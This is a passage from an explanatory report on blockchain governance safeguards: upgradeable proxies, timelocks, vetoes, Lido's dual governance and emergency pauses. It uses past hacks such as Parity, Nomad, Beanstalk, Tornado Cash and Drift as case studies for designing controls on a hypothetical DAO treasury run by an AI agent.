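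Attackers had already exploited a Parity set-up function on 19 July 2017, taking about $34 million from wallets where anyone could call the function a second time. Parity published a new library the next day but, according to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, never initialised the library itself. According to Sophos, Parity was advised to change the code but treated the change as an enhancement and left it for a later update.

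On 6 November a user named devops199 called the library's set-up function, became its owner and then called its kill function, which deleted the code. This disabled 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether, worth about $154 million according to Condon in *Postmortem*. The wallets' owners still had their keys, but the code that acted on their signatures no longer existed.

If each wallet had been a transparent proxy, its owners could have pointed it to a fresh copy of the library. A UUPS proxy would have failed like Parity's wallets, because its upgrade function would have disappeared with the implementation. In December 2017 Parity proposed changes to Ethereum that would have allowed new code at the library's old address. Hacking Distributed (2017) examined the security risks of restoring destroyed contracts this way. Ethereum never adopted the changes.

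Since 2024, selfdestruct on Ethereum has deleted a contract's code only if it runs in the same transaction that created it, so nobody could repeat this exact accident there. Leaving a proxy uninitialised is still dangerous, because a stranger who becomes its owner may be able to take its money. OpenZeppelin advises developers to initialise a proxy in the transaction that creates it and to lock the implementation's set-up function permanently.

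### The Nomad upgrade, 2022

Nomad, a bridge between blockchains, had code that was easy to replace, and a routine upgrade let anyone empty the bridge. It held tokens on Ethereum while people used equivalent tokens on other chains. Its contract released the originals only after receiving a message from the other chain and proof that the message belonged to an approved batch.

Each batch had a root, a hash that summarised its messages, and the contract kept a list of trusted roots. When someone presented a message, the contract looked up the root recorded for it. If nobody had proved the message, the result was zero, because unused storage on Ethereum reads as zero. The upgrade on 21 June 2022 marked zero as a trusted root, so the contract then accepted every unproved message. ITPro's *Nomad crypto bridge drained of $190 million through “chaotic” exploit* quotes the researcher samczsun, who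 pointed out that zero is a common starting value and usually harmless.

The vulnerability stayed open for 41 days. On 1 August an attacker withdrew 100 units of a token that tracks bitcoin, worth about $2.3 million according to Immunefi's *Hack Analysis*. Others realised they could copy the transaction, replace the attacker's address with their own and send it. Behnke (2022), in *The Nomad Bridge Hack*, counts 960 transactions, which reduced the bridge's holdings from $190,740,000 to $1,794 within hours.

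The code change was public for those 41 days, but publishing code helps only if someone competent reads it. Tong points out in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* that the faulty code was unaudited. An audit covers one version, and each upgrade introduces code that the auditors may never have seen. The FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Nomad had tested the code inadequately and was too poorly prepared to respond in time. It put the theft at $186 million and consumers' losses after recoveries at about $100 million. The company settled in December 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025).

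### How many contracts are upgradeable, and who controls them

Estimates of the share of contracts that are upgradeable depend heavily on which contracts researchers count. Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, examined all 50.8 million contracts published on Ethereum up to September 2022. They identified proxies by their behaviour, counting contracts that used delegatecall to forward calls to a contract with the same functions. They found that 14.2% of the contracts were proxies and that 32.2% of those proxies allowed upgrades, or about 4.6% of all contracts. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found a similar share, 3%, among 44 million contracts.

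The share of upgradeable contracts is much higher among those that people use to manage money. Tesseract Academy's *USDC Has a Different Upgrade Key on Every Chain* (2026) covers 6,316 contracts on seven blockchains, drawn from public lists of financial applications and tokens. It checked the storage slots where proxies keep their pointers and found that 28.9% of the contracts were upgradeable. This figure is more relevant to a DAO's treasury than those from the larger studies, which include every contract ever published.

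Most owners never upgrade their contracts. Wang and colleagues searched the first 18 million blocks of Ethereum and the first 32 million of BNB Smart Chain, up to about September 2023, for contracts that take their delegatecall target from storage. They found 830,387, and only about 10% of them had ever changed the target. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) reports a share of 1.8% in a sample of 32,186 proxies.

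To learn who controls the upgrades, Tesseract Academy followed each chain of ownership to its end, which was possible for 656 of the 1,827 upgradeable contracts:

| Final controller | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Multisig | 335 | 51.1% |
| Single key | 132 | 20.1% |
| Timelock | 109 | 16.6% |
| Another contract, not classified | 73 | 11.1% |
| Nobody, because the owner gave up control | 7 | 1.1% |

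Eight of the multisigs needed only one signature, so one key was enough to replace the code of 140 contracts, or 21.3%. The true share could be higher or lower, because nearly two-thirds of the upgradeable contracts are missing from the table. A single key on the blockchain may also belong to a company that requires several employees to approve its use, which outsiders can't check. A timelock delays an upgrade but doesn't reveal who can order it.

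Finding the address that can replace a contract's code takes care. Many contracts have a function called owner() that returns an address, but in 390 of the 656 cases that address could not replace the code. A proxy forwards the call to its implementation, which may have a different owner. Block explorers, the websites where people look up contracts, are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that Etherscan and its sister site BscScan failed to recognise 64,273 of 83,085 upgraded contracts.

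### Why the power to upgrade includes every other power

The treasury's pause function, list of markets and restrictions on the agent are all in the implementation, so anyone who can replace the implementation can remove them. That person can also add a function that sends the whole balance to themselves, because delegatecall lets the new code move any of the proxy's money and change any of its data.

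Wang and colleagues collected 37 upgrade-related incidents, in which more than $400 million was stolen or frozen. Fourteen of these were upgrades to malicious code, with losses of about $115 million, and most of the 14 began with stolen keys. In the largest, in October 2024, thieves obtained enough keys to defeat the multisig that protected Radiant, a lending market, and took about $58 million. Trail of Bits notes in *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) that replacing a single key with a multisig makes a compromise less likely but does not reduce the damage it can do.

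The dollar stablecoin USDC shows how an upgrade key can make a division of powers meaningless. On Solana, its issuer uses one 2-of-4 multisig to create tokens and another, with different signers, to freeze them. Tesseract Academy points out that this separation can't hold on Ethereum, because the account that can replace the contract's code can give itself both powers.

The 48-hour delay is only slightly more secure. A separate contract, the timelock, enforces it and holds the right to upgrade the treasury, so a new implementation cannot skip the wait for its own approval. But an approved proposal can transfer the upgrade right to an ordinary account, which can then replace the code without any delay. The guardian can cancel the proposal during the wait if the key holders notice what it does. Pausing the treasury might not help, because a pause blocks only the functions that check for it,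 and the upgrade function may not. Some projects also let their guardians bypass the delay and change code immediately, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), and such a guardian can do anything an owner can.

For the same reason, the treasury agent must not be able to call the upgrade function, directly or indirectly, just as it must not be able to change its own permissions. Who should have that power instead is as much a political question for the DAO as a technical one.

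A DAO can also put some rules in code that can't be upgraded. For example, it could keep its money in a small vault contract that has no proxy and sends funds only to approved markets, up to $5 million a day. The code that takes the agent's instructions could remain upgradeable, but replacing it would not raise the vault's limit. The DAO could not fix a mistake in the vault, just as Parity's customers could not fix their library, so the vault has to be simple enough for auditors to check thoroughly before any money goes in.

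## Delays before execution: governance timelocks and vetoes

Many DAOs put a timelock between approving an upgrade and executing it, because an upgrade does no harm until someone executes it. During the wait, anyone with the power to cancel the upgrade can do so, and users who dislike the upgrade can withdraw their money.

### From proposal to execution

Compound, a lending market on Ethereum, has one of the most widely copied timelocks. Holders of its COMP token vote on changes to its contracts. The blogger cursedid0l, in *Compound V2*, explains the timelock's code, and Compound's documentation gives the voting rules:

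1. Someone with at least 25,000 votes submits a proposal containing the exact contract calls to make.
2. After two days for review, the voting contract records how many votes each address has. Voting then lasts three days, and the proposal passes if it has a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour.
3. Anyone can now queue the proposal. The timelock adds its delay, two days, to the current time to get the earliest time of execution. It stores a hash of each call together with that time.
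4. Once the delay is over, anyone can execute the proposal. The timelock hashes the calls again, checks that the hashes match the stored ones and makes the calls.
5. If nobody executes the proposal within 14 days after the delay ends, it expires and can never run.

The proposer can cancel a proposal at any point before execution. Anyone else can cancel it if the proposer's votes have fallen below 25,000, so someone who borrows votes to make a proposal and then returns them risks having it cancelled. The timelock, rather than the voting contract, owns Compound's other contracts, so Compound has been able to replace the voting contract without changing their ownership.

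The stored hash prevents anyone from substituting a different call after the vote, but it covers only the contract's address and the data to send to it. If the code at that address changes during the wait, the hash still matches.

Many projects use OpenZeppelin's timelock instead, which assigns separate roles to the accounts that may schedule, cancel and execute actions. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* lists four states for an action: unset, waiting, ready and done. There is no expired state, so an action that nobody executes stays ready until someone cancels it. A DAO whose AI agent submits many proposals would need to cancel old ones, or somebody could execute a forgotten proposal months later in very different conditions.

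OpenZeppelin's timelock also applies to changes to its own delay, so the only way to shorten a 48-hour delay is to schedule the change and wait 48 hours. A project can still remove its timelock altogether, as the trading platform Drift did.

### How long projects wait

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 large Ethereum DAOs selected in May 2024. Half of them voted on the blockchain, so code carried out the results. Nine of these 24 had no delay after a vote, and the other 15 waited between one and three days. The 24 DAOs that voted on a website nearly all relied on a multisig to carry out the results, and its key holders could block a proposal by declining to sign.

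Some projects wait longer than three days. The figures below come from Compound's documentation, Centrifuge's *Guardian*, Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* and Braintrust's *Timelock*.

| Project | Business | Delay after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | Lending | 2 days |
| Centrifuge | Investment funds on blockchains | 48 hours |
| Lido | Staking ether | 3 days, or much longer if users object |
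| Braintrust | Freelance work | At least 7 days, and up to 14 for major upgrades |

### How long a delay needs to be

A delay of length *D* protects people only if they can do three things before it ends:

*T*(notice) + *T*(decide) + *T*(act) < *D*

Here *T*(notice) is the time until someone realises that the pending action may be harmful, *T*(decide) is the time it takes to agree on a response, and *T*(act) is the time it takes to cancel the action or leave.

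Suppose the invented DAO lets its AI agent submit proposals, and the agent proposes adding a market that is really a trap. The few members who vote approve it, and the proposal enters the 48-hour timelock on Friday at 18:00. A key holder notices the problem on Monday at 09:00, 15 hours after the delay ended. The guardian can still cancel the proposal if nobody has executed it, but a thief who owns the trap would have executed it on Sunday evening.

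A 72-hour delay would have left the guardian nine hours on Monday to investigate and collect four signatures. A seven-day delay would have left 105 hours. The DAO could also keep the 48-hour delay and have a monitoring program alert the key holders to every new proposal within minutes, provided someone reads the alerts at weekends. In Compound's design, anyone can queue a proposal that has passed, so an attacker can deliberately start the delay on a Friday evening or before a public holiday. The DAO therefore has to choose a delay long enough for the guardian to respond even at those times.

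Depositors often need longer to withdraw than a guardian needs to cancel a proposal. The guardian can cancel in a single transaction, but a depositor may first have to repay a loan or wait in a withdrawal queue. A 48-hour delay can therefore be long enough for the guardian to act but too short for depositors to get their money out.

### Actions that skip the timelock

A timelock delays only the calls that pass through it. In the hypothetical treasury, the agent's moves among approved markets bypass the timelock, so the agent could send $10 million to a market under attack. A two-day delay on these moves would make the agent nearly useless, because the interest rate it was seeking might be gone by the time the move executed. The delay would also let other traders see each large move in advance and profit from it.

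Real projects similarly delay some actions and not others. Centrifuge applies its 48-hour delay to changes that give an account new powers, while its guardian can pause the system immediately. In the forum discussion of *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, a proposal that gave Lido its current system of delays, a contributor explained that the new delays would not cover management of the DAO's treasury.

A 48-hour timelock gives people time to stop an agent from changing its rules, such as its list of markets or its spending limit. It doesn't stop bad trades that the rules allow. It also fails if even one powerful function bypasses it. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) gives the example of UPCX, a payments project, where a modified contract could transfer tokens without passing the timelock's checks.

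### Guardians who can cancel

Members could try to stop a queued proposal with another vote, but a three-day vote cannot finish within a 48-hour delay. Many DAOs therefore let a guardian cancel a proposal on its own. This power is much narrower than the power to upgrade. A corrupt guardian could block good proposals, but it couldn't take the treasury's money by cancelling them.

Attackers have often tried to take over DAOs by buying or borrowing votes. Pahari and colleagues reviewed 28 known attacks on DAOs and judged that different voting rules would have prevented 16 of them. In ten of the 16, the attacker acquired enough tokens to win a vote. Five of these ten attacks failed, each time because a trusted party vetoed the proposal or refused to carry it out. One of the successful attacks was on Yuan Finance, where someone had a veto but did not use it. The sample is small, but it suggests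 that a veto is often the last effective defence. Fifteen of the 48 DAOs in the study had nobody with a veto.

Compound also had nobody who could veto proposals when a group of accounts bought up COMP and tried to push through an unpopular one in July 2024. Two earlier versions had failed, so opponents may have expected the third to fail too. About 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes of voting, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Compound's voters then gave its community multisig the power to cancel malicious or technically unsound proposals. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026), which voters approved, extended this power to February 2030.

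The expiry date matters because a guardian that can cancel anything can cancel its own removal. OpenZeppelin's *Governance* warns of the same problem with accounts that can both schedule and cancel actions. If the guardian's role ends on a fixed date, the members can remove the guardian by not renewing the role. The DAO could also write its timelock so that the guardian cannot cancel a proposal to replace the guardian.

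Token holders can hold the veto themselves. A pilot proposed for Compound, listed on the DAO proposal tracker Goverland, would let three members of a five-member council approve changes to market settings on three smaller networks. Token holders would then have three days to block a change with 400,000 votes, followed by a one-day timelock. If 200,000 votes came in against the change, the veto period would grow by three days, which would make a last-minute surprise harder. The process would usually be quicker than Compound's seven days because changes would pass unless enough holders voted against them, but a harmful change could also pass if too few holders were paying attention.

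### Lido's dual governance

Lido lets its users lengthen the delay. It takes in their ether and stakes it, which means depositing it with operators who help run Ethereum and earn rewards. Users receive a token called stETH, which they can later exchange for their ether. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to the Lido contracts that manage users' ether. A fixed delay protects users poorly because, according to Lido's *Dual Governance 101*, withdrawing staked ether can take weeks or months when Ethereum's exit queue is long.

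Under dual governance, which LDO holders adopted in June 2025, an approved change normally waits three days according to Lido's guide, or four according to its explainer. Any stETH holder who objects can lock tokens in a contract called an escrow. If the locked tokens exceed 1% of all stETH, nobody can execute the change, and a longer delay replaces the normal one. sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Governance mechanism design*, give the formula for its length:

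*L*(*R*) = *L*min + (*L*max − *L*min) × (*R* − *R*₁) / (*R*₂ − *R*₁)

Here *R* is the share of stETH in the escrow, *R*₁ is 1%, *R*₂ is 10%, *L*min is 5 days and *L*max is 45 days. The delay grows linearly from 5 days when the escrow holds 1% of stETH to 45 days when it holds 10%.

Suppose there are 9 million stETH and holders lock 495,000 of them, or 5.5%. This is halfway between the two thresholds, so the delay is 5 + 40 × 0.5 = 25 days. The delay runs from when the locked share passed 1%, or from the DAO's latest proposal if that came later. If some objectors change their minds and the share falls to 2%, the delay shrinks to about 9.4 days. When the delay ends, a three-day warning period begins in which other holders can still lock tokens and extend the delay. The DAO then has at least five hours to execute the change. It can also cancel the change at any time during the delay and let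 the objectors unlock their tokens.

If more than 10% of stETH is still in the escrow after 45 days, Lido enters a state called rage quit. The system withdraws the objectors' ether from staking, and the DAO cannot execute anything until seven days after the withdrawal finishes. The objectors then wait 60 to 180 days to collect their ether, which stays in a contract that LDO holders cannot alter. *Dual Governance*, a note by Lido's analysts on these settings, explains that the long wait discourages people from paralysing the DAO with repeated rage quits.

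This relaxes the delay inequality but does not remove it. Most users no longer have to notice a harmful change, decide what to do and withdraw within three days. But holders of 1% of all stETH still have to react within that time, and much of the supply is held by exchanges, custodians and contracts whose customers cannot lock it quickly. A holder who spots a malicious change early might also withdraw quietly instead of locking their stETH, which would leave less to trigger the longer delay.

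Two research groups tested the settings before Lido adopted them. CollectifDAO simulated users' behaviour and found that their success in triggering the longer delay dropped sharply if the lower threshold was above 1.5%. 20squares used game theory and concluded that the system mostly works as intended against plainly malicious proposals, but it was less sure about proposals whose consequences are hard to judge. An AI agent's well-meant but mistaken proposal could easily be one of those.

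### Beanstalk, 2022

Beanstalk, which issued a stablecoin on Ethereum, required a 24-hour wait and still lost about $182 million in one transaction on 17 April 2022. Ordinary proposals went through a full voting period, but an emergency function for urgent repairs could execute any proposal that was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes.

The attacker submitted two proposals on 16 April. One offered $250,000 to a Ukrainian relief fund and drew most of the attention, according to Stephens's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. The other would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, but it referred to an address that had no code yet, so voters could not read what it would do.

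A day later the attacker took out a flash loan of more than $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because it is made and repaid in one transaction, which fails if the borrower does not repay. The loan gave the attacker about 79% of the votes, and the same transaction executed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan. Stephens estimates that the attacker kept about $80 million, while Halborn, a security company, puts it at $76 million. The rest went on fees, loan repayment and the poor prices that result from trading such large amounts quickly.

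Beanstalk's 24-hour delay came before the deciding votes. Anyone who checked the proposal during that time would have seen that it was well short of two-thirds, and there was no delay between reaching two-thirds and taking the money. Compound's order is safer because its delay starts after the result is known. Such a delay would at least have given Beanstalk's users a chance to withdraw. Compound also counts votes as they stood when voting opened, so a loan that lasts one transaction gives the borrower no votes.

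Halborn says the malicious proposal apparently went unnoticed during the 24 hours. It also cites Omniscia, Beanstalk's auditor, as saying nobody had audited the governance code before its release. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's developers disputed Omniscia's account of the attack.

The attack also depended on the emergency function being a shortcut for any proposal, including one that moved all the money. If the function could only have paused contracts, the same borrowed majority could have used it to cause a nuisance but not to steal anything.

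### Tornado Cash, 2023

Tornado Cash voters approved a proposal whose code changed after the vote. They thought they were approving a routine penalty for relayers, the operators who pass on users' withdrawals from Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, attributes the approval to the proposal's close resemblance to an earlier one.

The proposal's contract contained a hidden way to delete itself. After the vote, the attacker deleted the contract and put malicious code at the same address. On 20 May 2023, the attacker used this code to gain 1.2 million votes. There were only about 700,000 legitimate votes, so the attacker now controlled the DAO and could withdraw TORN, its voting token.

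A longer delay would have helped only if people had kept checking the code until execution. Those who read it before the vote and found nothing wrong had no obvious reason to look again. A timelock like Compound's would not have flagged a change in the code either, because the address and the data stayed the same.

Ethereum closed this route in 2024 when it restricted selfdestruct. But a proposal can still call an upgradeable contract, whose owner can replace its code during the wait. To prevent this, a DAO can have its timelock record a hash of the called contract's code when voting opens and block the call if the hash has changed. For a proxy, the timelock would have to check the implementation contract's code too.

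### Compound, 2021

In 2021 Compound's delay held up a repair while users claimed tokens they were not entitled to. On 29 September the DAO executed Proposal 62, which changed how Compound rewards lenders and borrowers with COMP. The proposal had passed by 729,781 votes to none. It contained a bug that allowed some users to claim far too much, which nobody had spotted during the review period, the vote or the timelock.

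Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that built Compound, said nobody had controls to turn off the rewards, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Compound has a guardian that can pause borrowing and some other functions, but not reward claims. Any repair had to go through the seven-day process.

Within hours, a member submitted Proposal 63 to switch the rewards off temporarily. It passed, but the member cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other applications that collect COMP for their users. According to Compound (2021), Proposal 64, a more careful repair, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* gives the date as 9 October.

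Leshner had estimated that the bug could affect at most 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million, because the faulty contract held no more than that. By mid-October the total was about 493,000, so more COMP must have reached the contract after his estimate. Users had claimed and returned 163,000, another 130,000 were still in the contract, and about 200,000 were missing. At roughly $300 each, the missing tokens were worth about $60 million.

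Leshner argued that the DAO should improve how it introduces changes, and Compound's members began to discuss stricter testing. Better testing would make such bugs rarer, but it would not speed up the next repair. A timelock delays repairs as well as attacks, so the same delay that gives people time to stop a bad change also leaves bugs in place for longer.

### Publishing a repair before it takes effect

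Compound's bug was already public when its members proposed a repair. But if a DAO's developers find a flaw that nobody else knows about, the timelock forces them to publish the repair before it can take effect. During the delay, anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out what the flaw is.

The danger depends on how quickly an attacker can turn the published repair into a theft. If the attacker needs time *A* and the delay is *D*, the contract is exposed for *D* − *A* whenever *A* is shorter than *D*. With a 48-hour delay, an attacker who needs 12 hours has 36 hours left to steal, and an AI system that needed one hour would have 47. If voters must see the code before they approve it, the voting period adds to the exposure. A longer delay gives members more time to catch a harmful upgrade, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit a published repair.

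AI is already speeding up the search for flaws. In 2026 a contributor to the *LIP-28 Dual Governance* discussion proposed extending Lido's emergency powers for a year, partly because AI tools were finding a growing number of weaknesses in financial contracts already in use. Partly with the help of such tools, people had recently found weaknesses in Lido's own contracts and reported them for a reward. Nobody had exploited these weaknesses. People had to find them from scratch, so the reports do not measure *A*. A published repair should make an attacker's task easier still, because it narrows the search to a few lines of code. A DAO would be unwise to count on *A* being longer than a day or two.

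The developers could keep the repair secret by publishing only a hash of the new code and revealing the code when it is executed. Members would then have to approve code they could not read, as Beanstalk's voters were asked to do, and a dishonest developer could use the same secrecy to hide a theft.

A small group with emergency powers can repair a flaw without a public waiting period. Lido has two emergency multisigs with the same seven key holders. Four holders can activate an emergency mode, and five can then execute waiting proposals or switch dual governance off. Lido intended these powers to expire on 20 June 2026, and the proposal to extend them acknowledged that users have to trust the key holders.

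After the 2021 bug, Compound's members discussed a rollback, a way for the community to reverse a faulty proposal. Restoring old code is less risky than installing new code because voters have already approved the old code and people have used it. A DAO could therefore allow a rollback after a few hours instead of 48. A rollback helps only when the latest upgrade introduced the flaw, and developers must check that the old code can read any data the new version has stored.

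The hypothetical DAO's best option for an older flaw is to have its guardian pause the affected functions before the developers publish anything. Attackers can then study the fix but can't exploit the flaw, if the pause covers the faulty code. Compound's pause would not have covered its faulty code in 2021. If the members need three days to vote, the treasury stays paused for at least five days, and the agent can't withdraw from a failing market during that time unless the pause exempts withdrawals.

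## Emergency pauses and the guardians who hold them

A pause takes effect as soon as a block includes the guardian's transaction, with no vote and no waiting period. It gives members time to use slower powers, such as replacing code. It cannot recover money that has already left, and it blocks honest users as well as thieves.

### How a pause works in code

A pause depends on a flag, a yes-or-no value in the contract's storage. Each function that the designers want to be able to stop checks the flag before doing anything else. A simplified version of the invented treasury might look like this in Solidity:

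```solidity
bool paused;

function pause() external {
    require(msg.sender == guardian);
    paused = true;
}

function unpause() external {
    require(msg.sender == timelock);
    paused = false;
}

function moveToMarket(address market, uint256 amount) external {
    require(!paused);
    require(msg.sender == agent);
    // send the money to the market
}

function repayLoan(uint256 amount) external {
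    require(msg.sender == guardian);
    // repay the loan; this works during a pause
}
```

A call fails if any `require` condition in it is false, so once the guardian has called `pause`, all the agent's calls to `moveToMarket` fail. The guardian can still repay the treasury's loans because `repayLoan` does not check the flag. Different accounts hold the rights to pause and unpause, so the guardian can stop the agent, but only a vote followed by the 48-hour delay can restart it.

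Some systems have several pause flags. Maple's *Emergency Pause* describes a lending platform whose administrators can pause everything, pause one contract, or exempt a named function from a wider pause so they can still make repairs. Chainlink's *PausePolicy*, a ready-made component, has a single flag. While that flag is on, the component rejects every call to the functions it protects, even if other rules would allow it.

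A contract can also store a time instead of a flag and refuse calls until that time has passed. Lido's contracts work this way, according to Lido's *GateSeal*, so they reopen automatically even if no one is left to unpause them.

A pause can only block later transactions. The thief who emptied Beanstalk did it in one transaction, which left no time to intervene. A pause would have helped far more at Nomad, where the thefts went on for hours. On Ethereum, an attacker who sees a guardian's pause waiting to enter a block can also offer a higher fee to get one more theft in first. Guardians can reduce this risk by sending the pause privately to the companies that assemble blocks.

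### Which functions should stay open

A pause can hurt people who have nothing to do with the emergency. If a lending market blocks repayments but still allows liquidations, borrowers can lose collateral without being able to protect it. Blocking liquidations too moves the risk to the lenders. Suppose a borrower owes $7 million against $10 million of ether, and ether falls 40% during the pause. The collateral is now worth $6 million, so the lenders will be $1 million short even if they receive all of it. Borrowers also need a few hours to repay after the market reopens, or liquidators will get to them first.

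Designers therefore try to leave open the functions that reduce risk. Besides a full pause, Aave's lending contracts have a milder setting that blocks new deposits and new loans in an asset but lets people repay and withdraw. Balancer, a trading platform, promised in *Emergency Pause* that users could always withdraw their tokens, even during a pause.

Leaving withdrawals open during a pause can also help a thief. According to the security company BlockSec, the attackers who robbed Balancer in 2025 first used a flaw to build up balances inside the platform, then withdrew them in separate transactions. A pause between the two steps would not have stopped the withdrawals if it had left them all open. At Nomad, the withdrawal function itself was faulty.

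The invented DAO has an easier choice because its treasury has only one owner. It can let the guardian repay loans and pull money out of markets during a pause, provided the code always sends that money back to the treasury. A thief who gained control of these functions could not choose a different recipient.

A pause also affects other contracts. If market B blocks withdrawals, the treasury's $40 million might be stuck there whatever the DAO's own guardian does, and any contract that promises its users instant access to deposits in B has to break that promise. In the OpenZeppelin forum thread *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, the original poster warned that a clever adversary could time a pause to severely harm a particular party. For instance, a trader with a pause key could block a rival's repayment just before a liquidation.

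### Why stopping is easier than restarting

Guardians usually have to decide before they know whether an alarm is real. Let *q* be the probability that it is, *L* the loss a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of pausing for nothing. Pausing is worthwhile on average if

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

Suppose the treasury has no loans and the agent adds one percentage point a year to the return on $50 million by moving it between markets. If members need a three-day vote and a 48-hour delay to unpause, a false alarm stops the agent for five days and costs about $6,800 in lost returns. If a real attack would take $10 million, the guardian should pause whenever *q*, the probability that the attack is real, is above about 0.07%, or one in 1,500. The threshold would be much higher for a busy lending market, where a needless pause could cause liquidations and keep thousands of people from their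 money.

Unpausing and upgrading deserve more scrutiny than pausing, because unpausing too early reopens the flaw to the attacker and an upgrade can replace every rule in the contract. Lewellen, who co-wrote a guide to security councils for OpenZeppelin, suggests a simple majority for pausing and a higher threshold for upgrades. The guide also suggests that council members commit to pausing within 30 minutes of detecting a severe attack. Participants in the forum discussion wanted pausing to be even easier. One suggested letting any one member of a group pause and any two resume, while others wanted two signatures even for a pause, with signers always on call.

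Making the restart hard can keep contracts restricted for longer than necessary. On 24 June 2023, Balancer's emergency group switched all pools of one type into recovery mode, a restricted state meant to keep simple withdrawals working. It had received a report of a flaw that the developers could not immediately confirm or rule out. The investigation began to suggest that many of the pools could safely leave recovery mode, but the group had no power to switch it off. *BIP-343* was a proposal to Balancer's voters to grant that power. When Balancer set the permissions for a newer type of pool in 2024, it gave the group the power to switch recovery mode both on and off from the start.

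### Four guardian designs

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) sorts emergency powers by scope, from a whole network down to a single account, and by who can use them: a fixed set of key holders, a council with a limited mandate, or the voters. Four well-known systems are set up quite differently.

| System | Who acts | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
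| Compound | A designated account or small multisig | Pause chosen functions, such as borrowing | In the original lending contracts, only a vote can lift the pause |
| Aave | Guardians with a limited emergency mandate | Pause one asset or a whole pool | The power to pause does not include the power to change code |
| Optimism | A security council | Take emergency action, including urgent upgrades | 75% of the members must approve |
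| Lido | A multisig for each group of contracts | Pause a contract for a preset period, initially 21 days | One use per contract, and no power to unpause |

Optimism is a rollup, a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum. Its council needs a high signing threshold, set at 75% of members, because an upgrade could redirect every user's money. That threshold becomes dangerous if members stop responding, so Optimism added a mechanism that removes inactive members and applies the 75% rule to those who remain. In a council of twelve, nine members must sign. If four stopped responding, the other eight could not act until the mechanism removed those four, after which six signatures would be enough.

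Lido's design is the most restrictive. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes it as the successor to GateSeal. People have to trigger it, although the name suggests an automatic mechanism. A multisig that pauses a contract immediately loses the right to pause that contract again until the DAO votes to restore it. Each multisig must also send a transaction called a heartbeat at least once a year to keep its powers. A group that has lost its keys therefore loses its powers automatically, but a yearly transaction is little evidence that a group's members would respond to an emergency at short notice.

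The DAO chose 21 days to allow about ten days for two consecutive votes, four days for a timelock and a week for analysis. If enough stETH holders object to the repair, Lido's dual governance can delay it beyond 21 days. Under GateSeal, Lido added a contract to deal with this. It can extend a pause until voters lift it, but only while an objection is holding up the normal process.

Elem and Talmon assessed their model against 705 exploits and found that emergency actions limited to one feature or account contained the damage about as successfully as broader ones, and slightly faster at the median. Guardians may have used narrow actions in the easier cases, when they already knew where the flaw was, but the finding still gives designers a reason to offer a narrow pause as well as a broad one.

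### Choosing a threshold

A guardian can fail because too few holders respond or because an attacker gains control of too many keys. If each of *n* holders is available with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* are available is

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. The same formula gives the risk of a takeover if *p* is instead the probability that an attacker controls a given key. The table uses assumed probabilities of 0.7 that each holder is reachable in time and 0.05 that each key is compromised.

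| Threshold | Enough holders respond | Attacker controls enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-7 | 99.98% | 30% |
| 2-of-7 | 99.6% | 4.4% |
| 4-of-7 | 87% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 | 65% | 0.0006% |
| 2-of-5 | 97% | 2.3% |
| 9-of-12 | 49% | About 1 in 3 billion |

The invented DAO's 4-of-7 guardian would fail to pause in about one emergency in eight. Letting any two of the seven holders pause would reduce that to about one in 260. The risk of a hostile takeover would rise to 4.4%, but the attacker would gain only the power to pause, which is a nuisance but wouldn't let them take the money. Cancelling proposals could still require four signatures. A 9-of-12 council is extremely hard to capture but would miss half of all emergencies under these assumptions, so it suits upgrades much better than pauses.

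All these figures depend on the holders failing independently, but in practice they often don't. If all seven live in similar time zones and are unreachable during the same 30% of the week, any threshold from 1-of-7 to 7-of-7 can be met 70% of the time. Lewellen's guide recommends a travel policy for council members partly because a conference can take several of them away from their keys at once.

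Attacks are correlated too. The holders may use the same signing software, trust the same colleagues and open the same files. If there is a 1% chance that one campaign compromises all seven keys, the risk of losing a 4-of-7 guardian is at least 1%, about 50 times the figure in the table. Requiring more signatures offers little protection if every signer trusts the same contact. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* recounts that the thieves who defeated Radiant's multisig in 2024 posed as a known contact and sent malware in a shared file.

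### Drift, 2026

On 1 April 2026, attackers took about $285 million from Drift, the largest exchange on Solana for perpetual futures (bets on a price, with no expiry date). They had tricked members of Drift's security council into approving transactions in advance. Any two of the council's five members could use its full administrative powers. Drift had adopted this arrangement only on 27 March, with a timelock of zero seconds. Hypernative's *The Drift Exploit* (2026) adds that four of the five signers were new.

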